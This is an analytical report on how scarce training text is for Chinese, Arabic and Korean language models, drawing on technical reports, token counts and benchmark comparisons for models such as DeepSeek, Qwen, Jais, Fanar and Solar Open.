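Liu Liehong, the head of the National Data Administration, has given a much more optimistic account than the warnings. In August 2025 he said that most Chinese models now train on data that is more than 60% Chinese, and that the share reaches 80% for some, according to TechNode's *China reports surge in token consumption as AI applications expand* (2025). He was speaking at a State Council press conference on China's digital achievements under its latest five-year plan (Xinhua, *China's data industry more than doubles in market size during 2021-2025 period*, 2025), so he had a reason to choose encouraging numbers.

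Neither TechNode nor Wang, who repeated the percentages in People's Daily that December, explains what was counted. Three things are unclear:

- The models. "Most models" could include hundreds of specialised chatbots, each counting as much as DeepSeek's biggest model.
- The stage of training. A company that fine-tunes an existing model on Chinese customer conversations could truthfully report 80%, even if pretraining was mostly in English.
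- The unit. A share of documents, bytes or datasets can differ a lot from a share of tokens.

The developers' technical reports provide a partial check. The table lists reports on four model families: Zhipu's GLM, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, and Moonshot's Kimi. Totals are in trillions of tokens.

| Model | Report | Pretraining tokens | What the report discloses about languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | 2022 | 0.4 | Half Chinese, half English |
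| Qwen | 2023 | up to 3 | Much of it Chinese and English, no split |
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | 2 | Mainly Chinese and English, no split |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 8.1 | 12% more Chinese than English |
| GLM-4 | June 2024 | about 10 | Mostly Chinese and English, plus 24 other languages |
| Qwen2 | July 2024 | 7 | About 30 languages, no split |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 14.8 | More languages than before, no split |
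| Qwen2.5 | December 2024 | 18 | No split |
| Qwen3 | May 2025 | 36 | 119 languages and dialects, no split |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 | No split |
| GLM-4.5 | August 2025 | 23 | Mostly English and Chinese web pages, no split |

A Chinese share can be calculated from only two of these reports, and it is below 60% in both. DeepSeek-V2 was trained on 12% more Chinese tokens than English ones. If every token was in one of those two languages, Chinese made up 1.12/2.12 of the total, or 53%, which is 4.3 trillion tokens. The share would be lower if DeepSeek counted code or text in other languages separately.

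Liu's percentages give implausible amounts when applied to newer models. Sixty percent of Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens would be 21.6 trillion tokens of Chinese, more than the roughly 16 trillion tokens of English in HPLT 3.0. Alibaba could have reached that total only by using a lot of synthetic or repeated text. The official statement isn't good evidence about how the leading models are trained, though it may well be true of smaller models or of fine-tuning.

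DeepSeek-V2's 4.3 trillion Chinese tokens give a text penalty of 0.05 in the corrected scaling law from the first section, compared with 0.03 for 20 trillion tokens and 0.10 for all the French in HPLT 3.0. A developer with that much Chinese is short of text only by the standards of English. DeepSeek collected this much partly by improving its cleaning. It reports recovering a large amount of web text that earlier filters had deleted by mistake, and adding more from the Chinese internet.

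### What developers did when they wanted more

The Qwen reports suggest that Alibaba ran short of good text before it ran short of text in general. For Qwen2, the company loosened its quality filters, which gave it 12 trillion tokens instead of 7 trillion. The model trained on the larger collection was not significantly better, so Alibaba used the smaller collection for its main models. The test covered all languages together, so it doesn't show how much of the rejected text was Chinese.

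For Qwen3, Alibaba obtained trillions of extra tokens by training a model to extract text from PDF files and having another model correct the result. It also had earlier Qwen models write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code. In its report, Alibaba doesn't say how much of either was in Chinese. But developers who can obtain the files could extract text from PDFs to add the journals and books that Xiong and Liu complain are missing.

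Moonshot's report on Kimi K2 gives the growing shortage of good human-written text as a reason for testing how best to reuse a limited stock of factual text. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions in English, a model trained ten times on the original text got 23.8% correct, while one trained once on each of ten rewritten versions got 28.9%. The report doesn't single out Chinese text, and in its example of translation, the company translated mathematics from other languages into English rather than Chinese.

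Training totals have kept growing, to 28.5 trillion tokens for GLM-5 and more than 32 trillion for both DeepSeek-V4 models. Any shortage of text hasn't yet stopped Chinese developers from using at least as much as Upstage did in Korea. However, these totals may include repeated and synthetic text, and they can grow without any increase in the amount of Chinese text.

### Is the gap wider in Chinese?

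The Next Web suggests that the data shortage explains part of the gap between Chinese and American models. If a lack of Chinese text were the main cause, Chinese models should trail American models by more in Chinese than in English.

An overall ranking can't test this because it mixes many skills into one number. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report covers models that are now old, but it is useful because it compares DeepSeek-V3 with two American rivals on similar kinds of test in English and Chinese.

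| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| English exam questions (MMLU) | 88.5 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| Chinese exam questions (C-Eval) | 86.5 | 76.0 | 76.7 |
| English facts (SimpleQA) | 24.9 | 38.2 | 28.4 |
| Chinese facts (Chinese SimpleQA) | 64.8 | 59.3 | 51.3 |

DeepSeek-V3's scores are the opposite of what the shortage theory predicts. On factual questions, it was 13 points behind GPT-4o in English and more than 5 points ahead in Chinese. On exams, it was about level with both American models in English and about 10 points ahead in Chinese. DeepSeek attributes the low English score on factual questions to devoting more of its training tokens to Chinese knowledge. With a fixed training budget, it had to choose between the two languages, and the model was weaker in English, which has far more text on the web.

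DeepSeek ran these tests itself, and questions from well-known Chinese exams may have been in its training data. But the language comparison on MMLU-ProX supports the same conclusion. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B beat Meta's Llama-3.3-70B by 15 points in English and by about 19 in Chinese. Llama is smaller and doesn't reason at length before answering, but those disadvantages apply in both languages.

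This test is flawed because American developers also have to get Chinese text from the public web, and they probably have less access to closed Chinese sources. If Chinese text were scarce for everyone, American models would suffer too, and the gap between the two countries might not widen. Comparing a model's Chinese with its own English is a fairer test of scarcity. On translated exams, Claude Fable 5.2's Chinese score is 99.6% of its English score, so an American company evidently can find enough text to bring Chinese almost level with English in general ability. Qwen3-235B reaches only 95.9% on the harder MMLU-ProX, but a shortage of Chinese text is an unlikely reason, because the model does better in Hindi, which has much less web text.

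More Chinese encyclopedias and journals could, however, improve models' local knowledge, just as Japanese text helped with questions about Japan. DeepSeek-V3 led on questions about Chinese facts but still got about a third of them wrong. Scores on the English and Chinese fact tests can't be compared because the questions are different and the Chinese ones seem easier.

The comparison also can't rule out a shortage of expert data. In the United States, companies such as Mercor and Scale AI pay mathematicians to annotate proofs and lawyers to mark up briefs, as Pierson and Wang describe in *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows*. A model that learned less from such experts would be worse at proofs in either language. The 2028 plan calls for expert labelling to increase this kind of data, the supply of which has little to do with the number of Chinese websites. Chips are another plausible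 cause of a gap in both languages. Developers described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026).

### Does distillation fill the gap?

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Pierson and Wang that Chinese laboratories rely heavily on distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, partly because government departments and companies don't share their data. American companies call much of this distillation unfair copying.

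Anthropic made the most specific accusation. In February 2026 it said that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In July, China's commerce ministry claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Both claims could be true, but each comes from a party to a commercial and political dispute.

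Even if Anthropic's numbers are right, distillation on this scale couldn't replace missing web text. Sixteen million exchanges, at a generous 5,000 tokens each, would total 80 billion tokens, less than half a percent of a current pretraining run. Anthropic also said that the exchanges were mostly about reasoning, coding and tool use, which depend little on Chinese text. A few billion tokens can be valuable in fine-tuning, where they show a model how to work through a long task, but there they replace the work of expensive human experts more than they replace Chinese text.

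Some distillation also happens by accident. In supplementary material to its 2025 article in *Nature*, DeepSeek wrote that it had not deliberately added synthetic text to V3's pretraining data, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Any developer who crawls the recent web will pick up such pages. Much deliberate distillation is uncontroversial, such as Alibaba's use of its own older models to write text for Qwen3, or the KORMo team's use of Qwen3 to write Korean text.

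Distillation from an American model is a poor substitute for Chinese sources of local knowledge. It can transfer only the facts about China that Claude or GPT has learned, and in DeepSeek's comparison both models got fewer such facts right than DeepSeek-V3 did.

### Exporting text

China's state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has also released a large collection of training data called WanJuan ("ten thousand scrolls"), which developers anywhere can download for free. Pierson and Wang say it covers history, law, medicine, literature and current events, and is designed to fit "mainstream Chinese values". It also comes in Arabic, Korean, Russian, Thai and Vietnamese.

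The 2028 plan reportedly calls on China to share its datasets worldwide. The April draft only encourages those who build datasets to take part in the global data ecosystem. Chen (2026) reports in *Why data may become China’s most durable advantage in the AI race* that some analysts think China can win the AI race more easily on data than on chips, although they too mention continuing scarcity and poor quality.

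A laboratory that gives away a dataset keeps its own copy, so free datasets don't prove that China has more text than it needs. Developers in Thailand or Vietnam could usefully add these datasets to their small stock of text. They would need to check the political and historical passages carefully, since even a small amount of Chinese state media can shift a model's answers in the Chinese government's favour.

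## What do the Arabic models show?

Arabic has more than 400 million speakers but accounts for only about 0.5% of web pages. Developers in the Gulf first built Arabic models from scratch, but now adapt models already trained on trillions of tokens, mostly in other languages. The adapted models are far better at mathematics and science than the older ones. On Arabic culture and dialects, small adapted models clearly beat general-purpose models of similar size, while large ones have only a slight lead or none.

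### Why Jais and Fanar changed course

The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi develops the Jais models with partners including the chip maker Cerebras. In 2023, they trained the first Jais, with up to 30 billion parameters, from scratch on Arabic, English and code. The Jais Team (2025) did the same on a larger scale in *Jais 2*, training models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on 624 billion tokens of Arabic and about 1.6 trillion tokens of general web text, mathematics and code.

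For Jais 3, released in November 2026, the team instead adapted K2 Horizon, a family of six open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. The same university had built K2 Horizon, so the team could use an existing model without depending on a foreign one. The university had pretrained most of the K2 Horizon models on about 22 trillion tokens.

*Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes two models that the Qatar Computing Research Institute trained on the same collection of about 1 trillion tokens, 40% of them Arabic. The institute trained Fanar Star, with 7 billion parameters, from scratch on about 3 trillion tokens by going through the collection three times. For Fanar Prime, it trained Google's Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, on another 650 billion tokens. Fanar Prime was the stronger model. It was slightly larger, but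 it also benefited from the 8 trillion tokens that Google had already used to train Gemma 2.

In *Fanar 2.0*, Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) therefore dropped training from scratch and adapted the newer Gemma 3, which has 27 billion parameters. They report about 120 billion tokens of training text, but the runs that went into the final model add up to 166 billion. The runs shared some text, which may explain the difference.

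The Fanar team says it made the change because it lacked the computing power to train a model of that size from scratch, and because it had concluded from its first models that the quality of the added text matters more than the amount when the original model has already been trained on trillions of tokens. Experiments by Longpre and colleagues also support this choice, because up to a certain amount of text, adapting an existing model worked better than training a new one.

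The Jais Team mainly wanted a model that could search the web, operate software and edit files for Arabic speakers. Developers train such skills mostly in English, and K2 Horizon already had them. According to *Jais 3*, the 70-billion-parameter Jais 2 scored below 1% on each of ten tests of such tasks, while the 3.7-billion-parameter Jais 3 model scored between 17% and 68%.

### What went into Jais 3

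The main stage of Jais 3's continual pretraining used 201.5 billion tokens for every model except the smallest, which used more because its tokenizer splits the same text into more pieces. *Jais 3* lists the sources of this text in unusual detail.

| Text | Tokens (billions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic web pages from 83 crawls | 28.4 | 14.1% |
| Arabic literature, poetry and news | 9.7 | 4.8% |
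| Arabic books supplied by partners | 11.9 | 5.9% |
| Arabic translations of K2 Horizon's reasoning texts | 30.9 | 15.3% |
| English conversations with translations into dialects | 26.9 | 13.4% |
| English web text rewritten as Arabic in Latin letters | 25.1 | 12.5% |
| Rewritten Arabic pages, and questions about them | 5.9 | 2.9% |
| Arabic chats, exams and exercises | 6.1 | 3.0% |
| English texts on finance and economics | 6.3 | 3.1% |
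| Text from K2 Horizon's own training | 50.4 | 25.0% |

The team counts the web pages and literature as natural Arabic, and these make up 19% of the total. Adding the partners' books, which the team lists separately, brings natural Arabic to about 25%, or 50 billion tokens. Translated and synthetic text makes up 44%, or about 38% excluding the English halves of the dialect conversations.

The last row is replay, which is text from the original model's training that developers mix in to preserve the model's existing skills. The team tested mixes with 10%, 25% and 50% replay, and 25% gave the best balance between learning Arabic and keeping those skills. Each Arabic source appeared once. A short final stage of 3.5 billion tokens and a much longer round of fine-tuning followed.

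### Why 28 billion tokens and not 624 billion?

One team had 624 billion Arabic tokens for one model but ran out of natural Arabic at a small fraction of that amount for its next. The two figures measure different things, but the published details explain only part of the gap.

The 624 billion tokens cover all the Arabic text for Jais 2, not just web pages. They include a reprocessed version of the Arabic text for the first Jais, whose developers used machine translation in pretraining. The Jais 2 team's description of the data doesn't separate natural from translated text, so readers can't tell how much of the total was originally written in Arabic.

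The cleaning rules also changed. For Jais 2, the team loosened its filters and kept a page unless most of it was rubbish. For Jais 3, the team removed duplicates across the whole web collection, then filtered out another third of the tokens.

Some older counts may have been wrong. The team recounted the text it had gathered for Jais 3 and found that the suppliers' figures were off by up to a factor of eight. In one case, someone had counted every character of some unreadable binary files as a token. *Jais 3* doesn't identify the collections with wrong counts, so these errors may not have affected the 624 billion figure.

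The tokenizer probably explains little of the difference between Jais 2 and Jais 3, because the team designed both models' tokenizers for Arabic. Jais 3's tokenizer uses 1.86 tokens per Arabic word, compared with 4.17 for an older OpenAI tokenizer.

Jais 3 also needed less new Arabic because K2 Horizon had already trained on a good deal of it. About 7% of K2 Horizon's pretraining text was multilingual, or 1.5 trillion tokens for most of the models. An equal split among the 17 languages would give each 90 billion tokens, and Arabic had the second-largest share. K2 Horizon had therefore probably trained on more Arabic before the adaptation than the 28.4 billion tokens of web pages that the Jais Team added.

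The 28.4 billion tokens are what one team kept from one collection, and they can't be all the usable Arabic on the web. The first Fanar's developers had 306 billion tokens of Arabic web text after filtering and removing duplicates. They also had 55 billion tokens from news, books, encyclopedias and other sources, and 49 billion tokens of translations.

The difference affects estimates of how short of text Arabic is. Under the corrected scaling law in the first section, 624 billion tokens carry a text penalty of 0.10, the same as the French in HPLT 3.0, while 28.4 billion carry a penalty of 0.31. The Fanar collection suggests that Arabic is closer to French than the Jais 3 figure implies. It also shows how little a language's share of the web limits its share of a training mixture, since Arabic has 0.5% of web pages but supplied 40% of the tokens.

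### How much difference does more Arabic make?

Both teams tested different shares of Arabic in small models before their main runs. For *Jais 2*, the Jais Team compared a training mixture with 20% Arabic to one with 8% Arabic and more mathematics and code. Models with 6.7 billion parameters averaged 43.8% on Arabic versions of common English tests when trained with more Arabic, and 43.3% with less. The English averages were almost equal.

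Changing the English text made about as much difference to the Arabic scores. The team tried three English web collections in models with 1.3 billion parameters, and the average Arabic score ranged from 40.7% to 41.4%. It chose the collection that worked best for Arabic, even though another did better in English at most model sizes.

For the first Fanar, Abbas and colleagues raised the Arabic share of the training data to 70% in models with 1 billion parameters. The score on an Arabic translation of HellaSwag rose by two points, but English scores fell by six. They decided to start with more English and increase the Arabic share later in training.

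Better cleaning helped more than a larger share of Arabic. Small models trained on text the Fanar team had filtered scored about four points higher on the Arabic HellaSwag than models trained on text filtered by the first Jais model's rules. All these tests are translated from English, so they mostly measure general ability. A larger share of Arabic might help more with poetry or local history.

Careless filters can also create a shortage of data. The Jais Team found that its standard rules would have discarded 38% of Arabic Wikipedia's articles, although only about 0.2% of the text they removed was junk. One rule rejected news paragraphs because they contained capitalised abbreviations such as CNN. The duplicate finder marked 63,485 Wikipedia articles for removal, but a closer check of pairs found six real duplicates. Many of the marked articles were short, nearly identical entries on Moroccan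 villages.

### What did Fanar gain?

Fanar 2.0 scores well above its predecessor, but it is also three times as large and starts from a newer version of Gemma. A fairer comparison is with Google's fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 27B, because both started from the same pretrained model. The table gives the scores, in percent, that Abbas and colleagues report for the three models.

| Test | Fanar Prime, 9B | Google's Gemma 3, 27B | Fanar 2.0, 27B |
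|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU translated into Arabic | 58.3 | 67.7 | 67.4 |
| Arabic school and university exams (ArabicMMLU) | 67.4 | 72.2 | 74.7 |
| Arabic language (AraLingBench) | 60.6 | 63.3 | 68.7 |
| Reading in dialects (Belebele) | 83.3 | 85.5 | 86.8 |
| Arabic cultural values (ACVA) | 79.7 | 80.2 | 82.7 |
| MMLU in English | 71.3 | 77.4 | 78.9 |

On the translated MMLU, Fanar 2.0 gained nine points over its predecessor, but Google's own version of Gemma did just as well without the extra Arabic, so the larger, newer starting model is enough to explain the gain. The extra training seems to have added five points on Arabic language and two or three on local exams and culture. Fanar 2.0 was worse at mathematics, solving 81.0% of the competition problems in MATH-500, compared with 88.6% for Google's version. The two teams fine-tuned their models differently, so not all of these differences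 come from the Arabic text.

Scores taken during pretraining isolate its effect better. The Fanar team trained three versions of the model: one on its best curated text, one with added educational web pages, and one mostly on English pages paired with Arabic translations. After 50 billion tokens of the curated text, the average score on a set of Arabic tests was still 63.3%. It rose to 65.1% only after a final 8 billion tokens of training, during which the adjustments to the model's parameters were made steadily smaller.

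The version trained on translations first fell to 57.3%, then rose to 65.6%, the best score of the three, after the same final step. The finished model, a weighted average of the parameters from all three runs, scored 66.6%, 3.3 points more than the original Gemma. Its English average hardly changed. How the team finished and combined the runs thus mattered at least as much as the amount of Arabic in them.

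### Errors in the Arabic tests

Before testing Jais 3, the team checked 15 sets of Arabic questions for errors, in four steps:

1. It had several strong models answer the questions and picked out every question that at least one of them got wrong.
2. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each examined those questions and the official answers.
3. The team deleted a question only if all three models found a serious fault in it.
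4. Arabic speakers reviewed a random sample of the deleted questions.

This removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% in a small cultural test to 18.2% in a medical one. In about half of the deleted questions, at least two of the three models judged the official answer wrong. One answer key listed 15 members for NATO, which has 32. A translated arithmetic problem asked how many letters a child writes when copying out the alphabet several times. The official answer of 130 was based on the 26-letter English alphabet, but the Arabic alphabet has 28 letters, so the correct answer is 140.

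Deleting faulty questions changed some results a lot. The largest Jais 3 model's score on the medical test rose by 13.7 points.

The method has two weaknesses. It misses errors in questions where all the strong models' answers matched the answer key. Two of the three judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, also appear in the comparison with Jais 3, and a model that lacks knowledge of a local custom might label a good question about it ambiguous. Requiring all three judges to agree makes such mislabeling less likely but doesn't rule it out, because they may all lack the same knowledge.

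A model may also run incorrectly even when the questions have been checked. In the Jais Team's tests, Fanar 2.0 scored 34.2% on questions about Arab culture, while the older and smaller Fanar scored 77.3%. In two-part conversations, Fanar 2.0's second replies received the lowest possible mark. A technical fault is a more likely cause than such a large drop in ability, so the Fanar team's own results are a better guide to its model.

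### How good is Jais 3?

Jais 3's average Arabic scores were between 9 and 35 points higher than those of the K2 Horizon models it started from. Pretraining on Arabic text can't explain all of this gain, because the team also fine-tuned the models and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check. In one experiment, reinforcement learning alone raised scores by about five points on following instructions in Arabic and ten on grammatical analysis, but by less than one on ArabicMMLU.

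The table compares the largest Jais 3 model with Alibaba's Qwen3.5, an open model of similar size, and with two closed models. All scores are percentages reported in *Jais 3*.

| Test | Jais 3, 375B | Qwen3.5, 397B | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArabicMMLU | 89.3 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 95.6 |
| Arab culture | 89.8 | 89.1 | 89.8 | 95.7 |
| Understanding Arabic poetry | 73.2 | 69.3 | 84.0 | 87.3 |
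| Law of the United Arab Emirates | 71.3 | 71.6 | 77.3 | 78.3 |
| Identifying dialects | 71.1 | 62.3 | 60.4 | 74.3 |
| Short factual questions in Arabic | 8.5 | 53.0 | 29.4 | 72.9 |

Jais 3 is roughly level with Sonnet 5 on exams and culture, well ahead on dialects, and behind on poetry and law. On Emirati law it scored about the same as a general-purpose Chinese model, which is surprising for a model from an Abu Dhabi team. Gemini leads in every row. Jais 3 beat all three rivals on a test of following Arabic spelling and formatting rules, with 93.9%, but the Jais Team designed that test and had trained its model on similar tasks.

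The last row exaggerates the gap in knowledge. Its score combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share of its attempts that are right, and Jais 3 often declines to answer. The largest model declined to answer 77% of the Arabic questions it didn't get right, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With less thinking time, Jais 3 guesses more and its score goes up.

Arabic training makes the most difference in small models. The Jais 3 model with 0.9 billion parameters scored 70.4% on ArabicMMLU, the same as the 8-billion-parameter Jais 2 and seven points more than the best rival of similar size. It beat its rivals on all ten tests of Arabic culture, religion and language. Among models with about 30 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 4 beat both Jais 3 models on seven of the ten. A large general-purpose model seems to learn most of what these tests cover, while a small one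 can't learn as much, and its developers can choose to prioritize Arabic.

Older models trained from scratch still do well in a few areas. The 70-billion-parameter Jais 2 scored 73.6% on poetry, slightly more than the largest Jais 3. ALLaM, a 7-billion-parameter model that the Saudi company Humain trained from scratch, did better than Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol at checking statements against the Quran and the sayings of Muhammad, but it beat GPT-5.6 Sol by only ten questions out of 231.

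ALLaM also did well on grammar in the Fanar team's tests, scoring 74.7% on AraLingBench against Fanar 2.0's 68.7%. But on the Jais Team's grammar test, Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters scored 93.0% and ALLaM 67.5%, so ALLaM's result on AraLingBench doesn't prove that a model has to start with Arabic to master its grammar. *Jais 3* includes results for the general-purpose Falcon-H1 models, but not for Falcon-H1-Arabic, another recent Arabic model.

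Adapting K2 Horizon to Arabic did little harm to its other skills at most model sizes. On tests that involve carrying out tasks, mostly in English, the models with up to 36 billion parameters improved on 21 scores, stayed level on 9 and fell on 8. The largest model improved on none of the seven scores available for comparison and fell on four.

K2 Horizon's largest model fell five points from 69.1% on a test of office work in Arabic, perhaps partly because some of its training examples came from a weaker model. The team taught this skill with 2,180 recorded examples, including some from the Chinese model MiniMax-M3, which scored 49.5% on the test. K2 Horizon's smaller models started below that score and improved by 15 to 38 points, with help from later training.

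In English, the largest Jais 3 model scored 97.9% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, ahead of Qwen3.5's 90.0%. On MMLU-Pro, a hard academic test, it scored 83.5% and Qwen3.5 scored 88.7%.

### Dialects

The shortage of Arabic text is worst in the dialects that people speak. Schools, newspapers and governments use Modern Standard Arabic, but nobody speaks it as a first language. At home and on social media, people use Egyptian, Moroccan, Gulf and other dialects, some of which differ so much that their speakers can't understand each other. The dialects have no standard spelling, and many people type them in Latin letters, known as Arabizi.

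The curated dialect text for Jais 2 covered 17 varieties but came to only 600 million tokens, about 0.1% of the model's Arabic data. For Jais 3, the team generated far more by using Jais 2 and the Chinese model GLM-5 to translate English conversations into dialects. Another model graded the translations for accuracy and naturalness. This produced about 15 billion tokens of dialect, not counting the English originals. Another 25 billion came from turning English web pages into Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine and Moroccan Arabizi.

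The models do well on tests of dialect understanding. The 7-billion-parameter Jais 3 scored 83.6% on exam questions in five dialects, compared with 54.6% for the 8-billion-parameter Jais 2. Much of that gain probably comes from better subject knowledge, since scores on ordinary Arabic exams rose too. Identifying a dialect depends more on the language itself, and even the smallest Jais 3 model matched the 70-billion-parameter Jais 2 on that task, scoring 65.9%.

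Machine-made Arabizi was less successful. When asked to convert Egyptian text between Arabic and Latin letters, the 7-billion-parameter Jais 3 scored 77.0% and the smaller Jais 2 model scored 88.8%. The three smallest Jais 3 models all scored about 79% on Moroccan, so extra parameters didn't help. Jais 2's developers built quality-checked fine-tuning data specifically for Egyptian and Moroccan, which may have taught Arabizi conventions better than billions of automatically converted tokens.

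A model can also do well in dialects without a special programme for them. Gemma 4 beat the 32-billion-parameter Jais 3 on six of seven dialect tests, though never by more than 1.3 points. Abbas and colleagues report that Fanar 2.0 scored only slightly higher than Google's Gemma 3 on general-knowledge questions, with 66.0% against 64.3% in Egyptian and 68.1% against 65.6% in Levantine.

### Too little scientific text

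Arabic is also short of text on science and technology. The first Fanar's English collection included 65 billion tokens of scientific writing, but the published breakdown of its natural Arabic text has no science category. Abbas and colleagues filled part of the gap by translating scientific papers and encyclopedias from English. People compared three translation systems on 82 samples from such papers and judged none of the translations good in 18% of cases, compared with 11% for encyclopedia articles.

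The team also worked around the gap by dividing questions between its two models. A program sent science and reasoning questions to Fanar Prime, which could draw on what Gemma had learned before the adaptation. It sent most other questions, except religious ones, to Fanar Star.

The Jais Team translated reasoning texts from K2 Horizon's training data, but its translation system often truncated long mathematical derivations. The team therefore reduced mathematics from 31% of the planned translations to about 14%. People checked only 50 short samples of the translated text and rated them 4.95 out of 5 on average, so errors in longer passages could easily have gone unnoticed.

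These problems had little visible effect on the test scores. On Arabic-language questions about science and technology, the 3.7-billion-parameter Jais 3 scored 91.7% and the 70-billion-parameter Jais 2 scored 75.7%. On mathematics questions from a Saudi aptitude test, they scored 96.2% and 40.7%, respectively. Jais 3 inherited its scientific knowledge and its tendency to reason at length from K2 Horizon, which had learned them mostly from text in languages other than Arabic.

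Both tests are multiple choice, however, so a model can answer a chemistry question correctly without knowing the Arabic terms it would need to explain the reaction to a student. It would have to learn those terms from Arabic scientific writing or good translations.

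## What do other countries' models show?

South Korea is the best-documented case of a country building large models from scratch in a language with a small web share. Its newest models score slightly higher than foreign open models of similar size on questions about Korean culture and law. They do worse on Korean science questions and on some tests of Korean grammar. The local advantage is much larger in small models.

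### Solar Open

Upstage released Solar Open in January 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 12 billion of its 102 billion parameters for each token. The *Solar Open Technical Report* breaks down the model's 19.7 trillion pretraining tokens as follows.

| Text | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|
| General English | 13.0 |
| Mathematics and code | 3.7 |
| General Korean | 1.1 |
| Japanese | 0.8 |
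| Other languages | 0.8 |
| Finance, medicine and law | 0.4 |

The 4.5 trillion synthetic tokens are spread across these categories. In one passage Upstage describes all of them as Korean, but that seems inconsistent with a total of 1.1 trillion tokens for general Korean. The synthetic share rose from 10% in the first phase to 64% in a later one, while the quality filters became stricter. The last phase included half a trillion tokens of Korean text that people had selected.

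Upstage then trained the model on another 1.15 trillion tokens, mostly worked solutions to problems. About half of this text was Korean, and about 80% was synthetic. Solar Open was therefore trained on roughly 1.7 trillion tokens of Korean in total, much of it machine-written.

During pretraining, Upstage compared Solar Open's progress with GLM-4.5-Base, a Chinese model of about the same size that had trained on 23 trillion tokens. Solar Open matched GLM-4.5-Base on three English tests after training on about 48% as many tokens, and on Korean versions of the same tests after 77%. These percentages count tokens in all languages.

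Oddly, a Korean model took longer to catch up in Korean than in English. One reason may be that the selected Korean text came at the end of training. Upstage calls the comparison preliminary. The saving doesn't show that Korean text is especially valuable, because some of the saving could come from distillation.

Solar Open's tokenizer brings a more certain benefit. In Korean answers from chat models, one of its tokens covers 4.69 bytes, compared with 3.45 for OpenAI's GPT OSS and 3.19 for DeepSeek-V3. The same answer therefore takes 26% fewer tokens than with OpenAI's tokenizer and 32% fewer than with DeepSeek's, which makes the model cheaper to run and lets it handle longer documents. Upstage's Korean collection is also larger than its count of 1.1 trillion tokens suggests, since it would be about 1.6 trillion with DeepSeek's tokenizer. Newer foreign tokenizers have narrowed the gap, and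 on general Korean text Solar Open uses 19% fewer tokens than Qwen3.5.

The table compares the finished model with two open models of similar size. Scores are percentages.

| Test | Solar Open, 102B | GPT OSS, 117B | GLM-4.5-Air, 110B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean professional exams (KMMLU-Pro) | 64.0 | 62.6 | 60.7 |
| Korean language and culture (CLIcK) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 48.3 |
| Korean language and culture (HAERAE) | 73.3 | 70.8 | 42.6 |
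| Korean law | 65.5 | 62.8 | 60.6 |
| Korean medical exams | 84.4 | 75.8 | 80.5 |
| Korean linguistics (KoBALT) | 44.3 | 52.6 | 40.3 |
| Competition mathematics in Korean | 80.0 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Graduate-level science in English | 68.1 | 78.0 | 75.8 |

Solar Open leads GPT OSS by one to three points on culture, law and professional exams, and by almost nine in medicine. It trails by eight to ten points in linguistics, mathematics and science. The linguistics result, surprising for a Korean model, may be because KoBALT's questions require careful analysis of grammar and meaning. Stronger reasoning may help more on such questions than training on more Korean text.

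GLM-4.5-Air's scores on CLIcK and HAERAE look too low for a model that nearly matched the others on the professional exams. Perhaps the scoring program couldn't read some of its answers.

### How much Korean text is there?

Korean accounts for 0.9% of websites in W3Techs' count, half the share of Polish. Yet the phone company SK Telecom has crawled 1.37 trillion tokens of Korean web text, according to its *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). That is more than twice the amount of French text in HPLT 3.0, although the two counts use different tokenizers. The corrected scaling law gives a text penalty of about 0.08 for 1.37 trillion tokens, compared with 0.10 for the French text.

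KORMo also started with more than a trillion tokens of Korean, but had only 42.5 billion left after filtering. SK Telecom's figures suggest why the two accounts of Korean differ so much. The company trained its A.X K2 model in stages and used much stricter filters in the second stage. The table shows how many different tokens it took from each web collection.

| Web text | Collected | Used in stage 1 | Used in stage 2 |
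|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9.1 trillion | 3.68 trillion (40%) | 0.22 trillion (2.4%) |
| Korean | 1.37 trillion | 1.12 trillion (82%) | 0.06 trillion (4.4%) |

The strict selection left 60 billion Korean tokens, close to KORMo's total. Korean developers seem to have plenty of ordinary text but much less of the kind they most want. SK Telecom made part of the cut by choice, because it also had to fit the text into a limited training run.

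English has 55 times as many websites as Korean, but SK Telecom used only 3.3 times as much English web text as Korean in the first stage of training its model. Korean web pages supplied at least 17% of the tokens in that stage.

Computing power, rather than a shortage of text, limited how much data SK Telecom used in pretraining. The company had 16.2 trillion candidate tokens in all languages but could pretrain on only about 8.2 trillion.

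### Missing subjects

Korean text is also spread unevenly across subjects. KT, another phone company, sorted its model's training text by subject and reported the results in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026). The humanities and social sciences dominated, while applied sciences made up 0.1% of the tokens. Early versions of the model did badly in physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics, computer science and economics.

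KT's filters discarded over 80% of the Korean pages from Common Crawl, so more crawling would probably have helped little. KT instead had models write Korean textbook passages on subjects missing from its data, rewrite some of the rejected pages, and turn English pages into Korean formats such as the reading passages in the university entrance exam. Synthetic text made up about 14% of the final collection.

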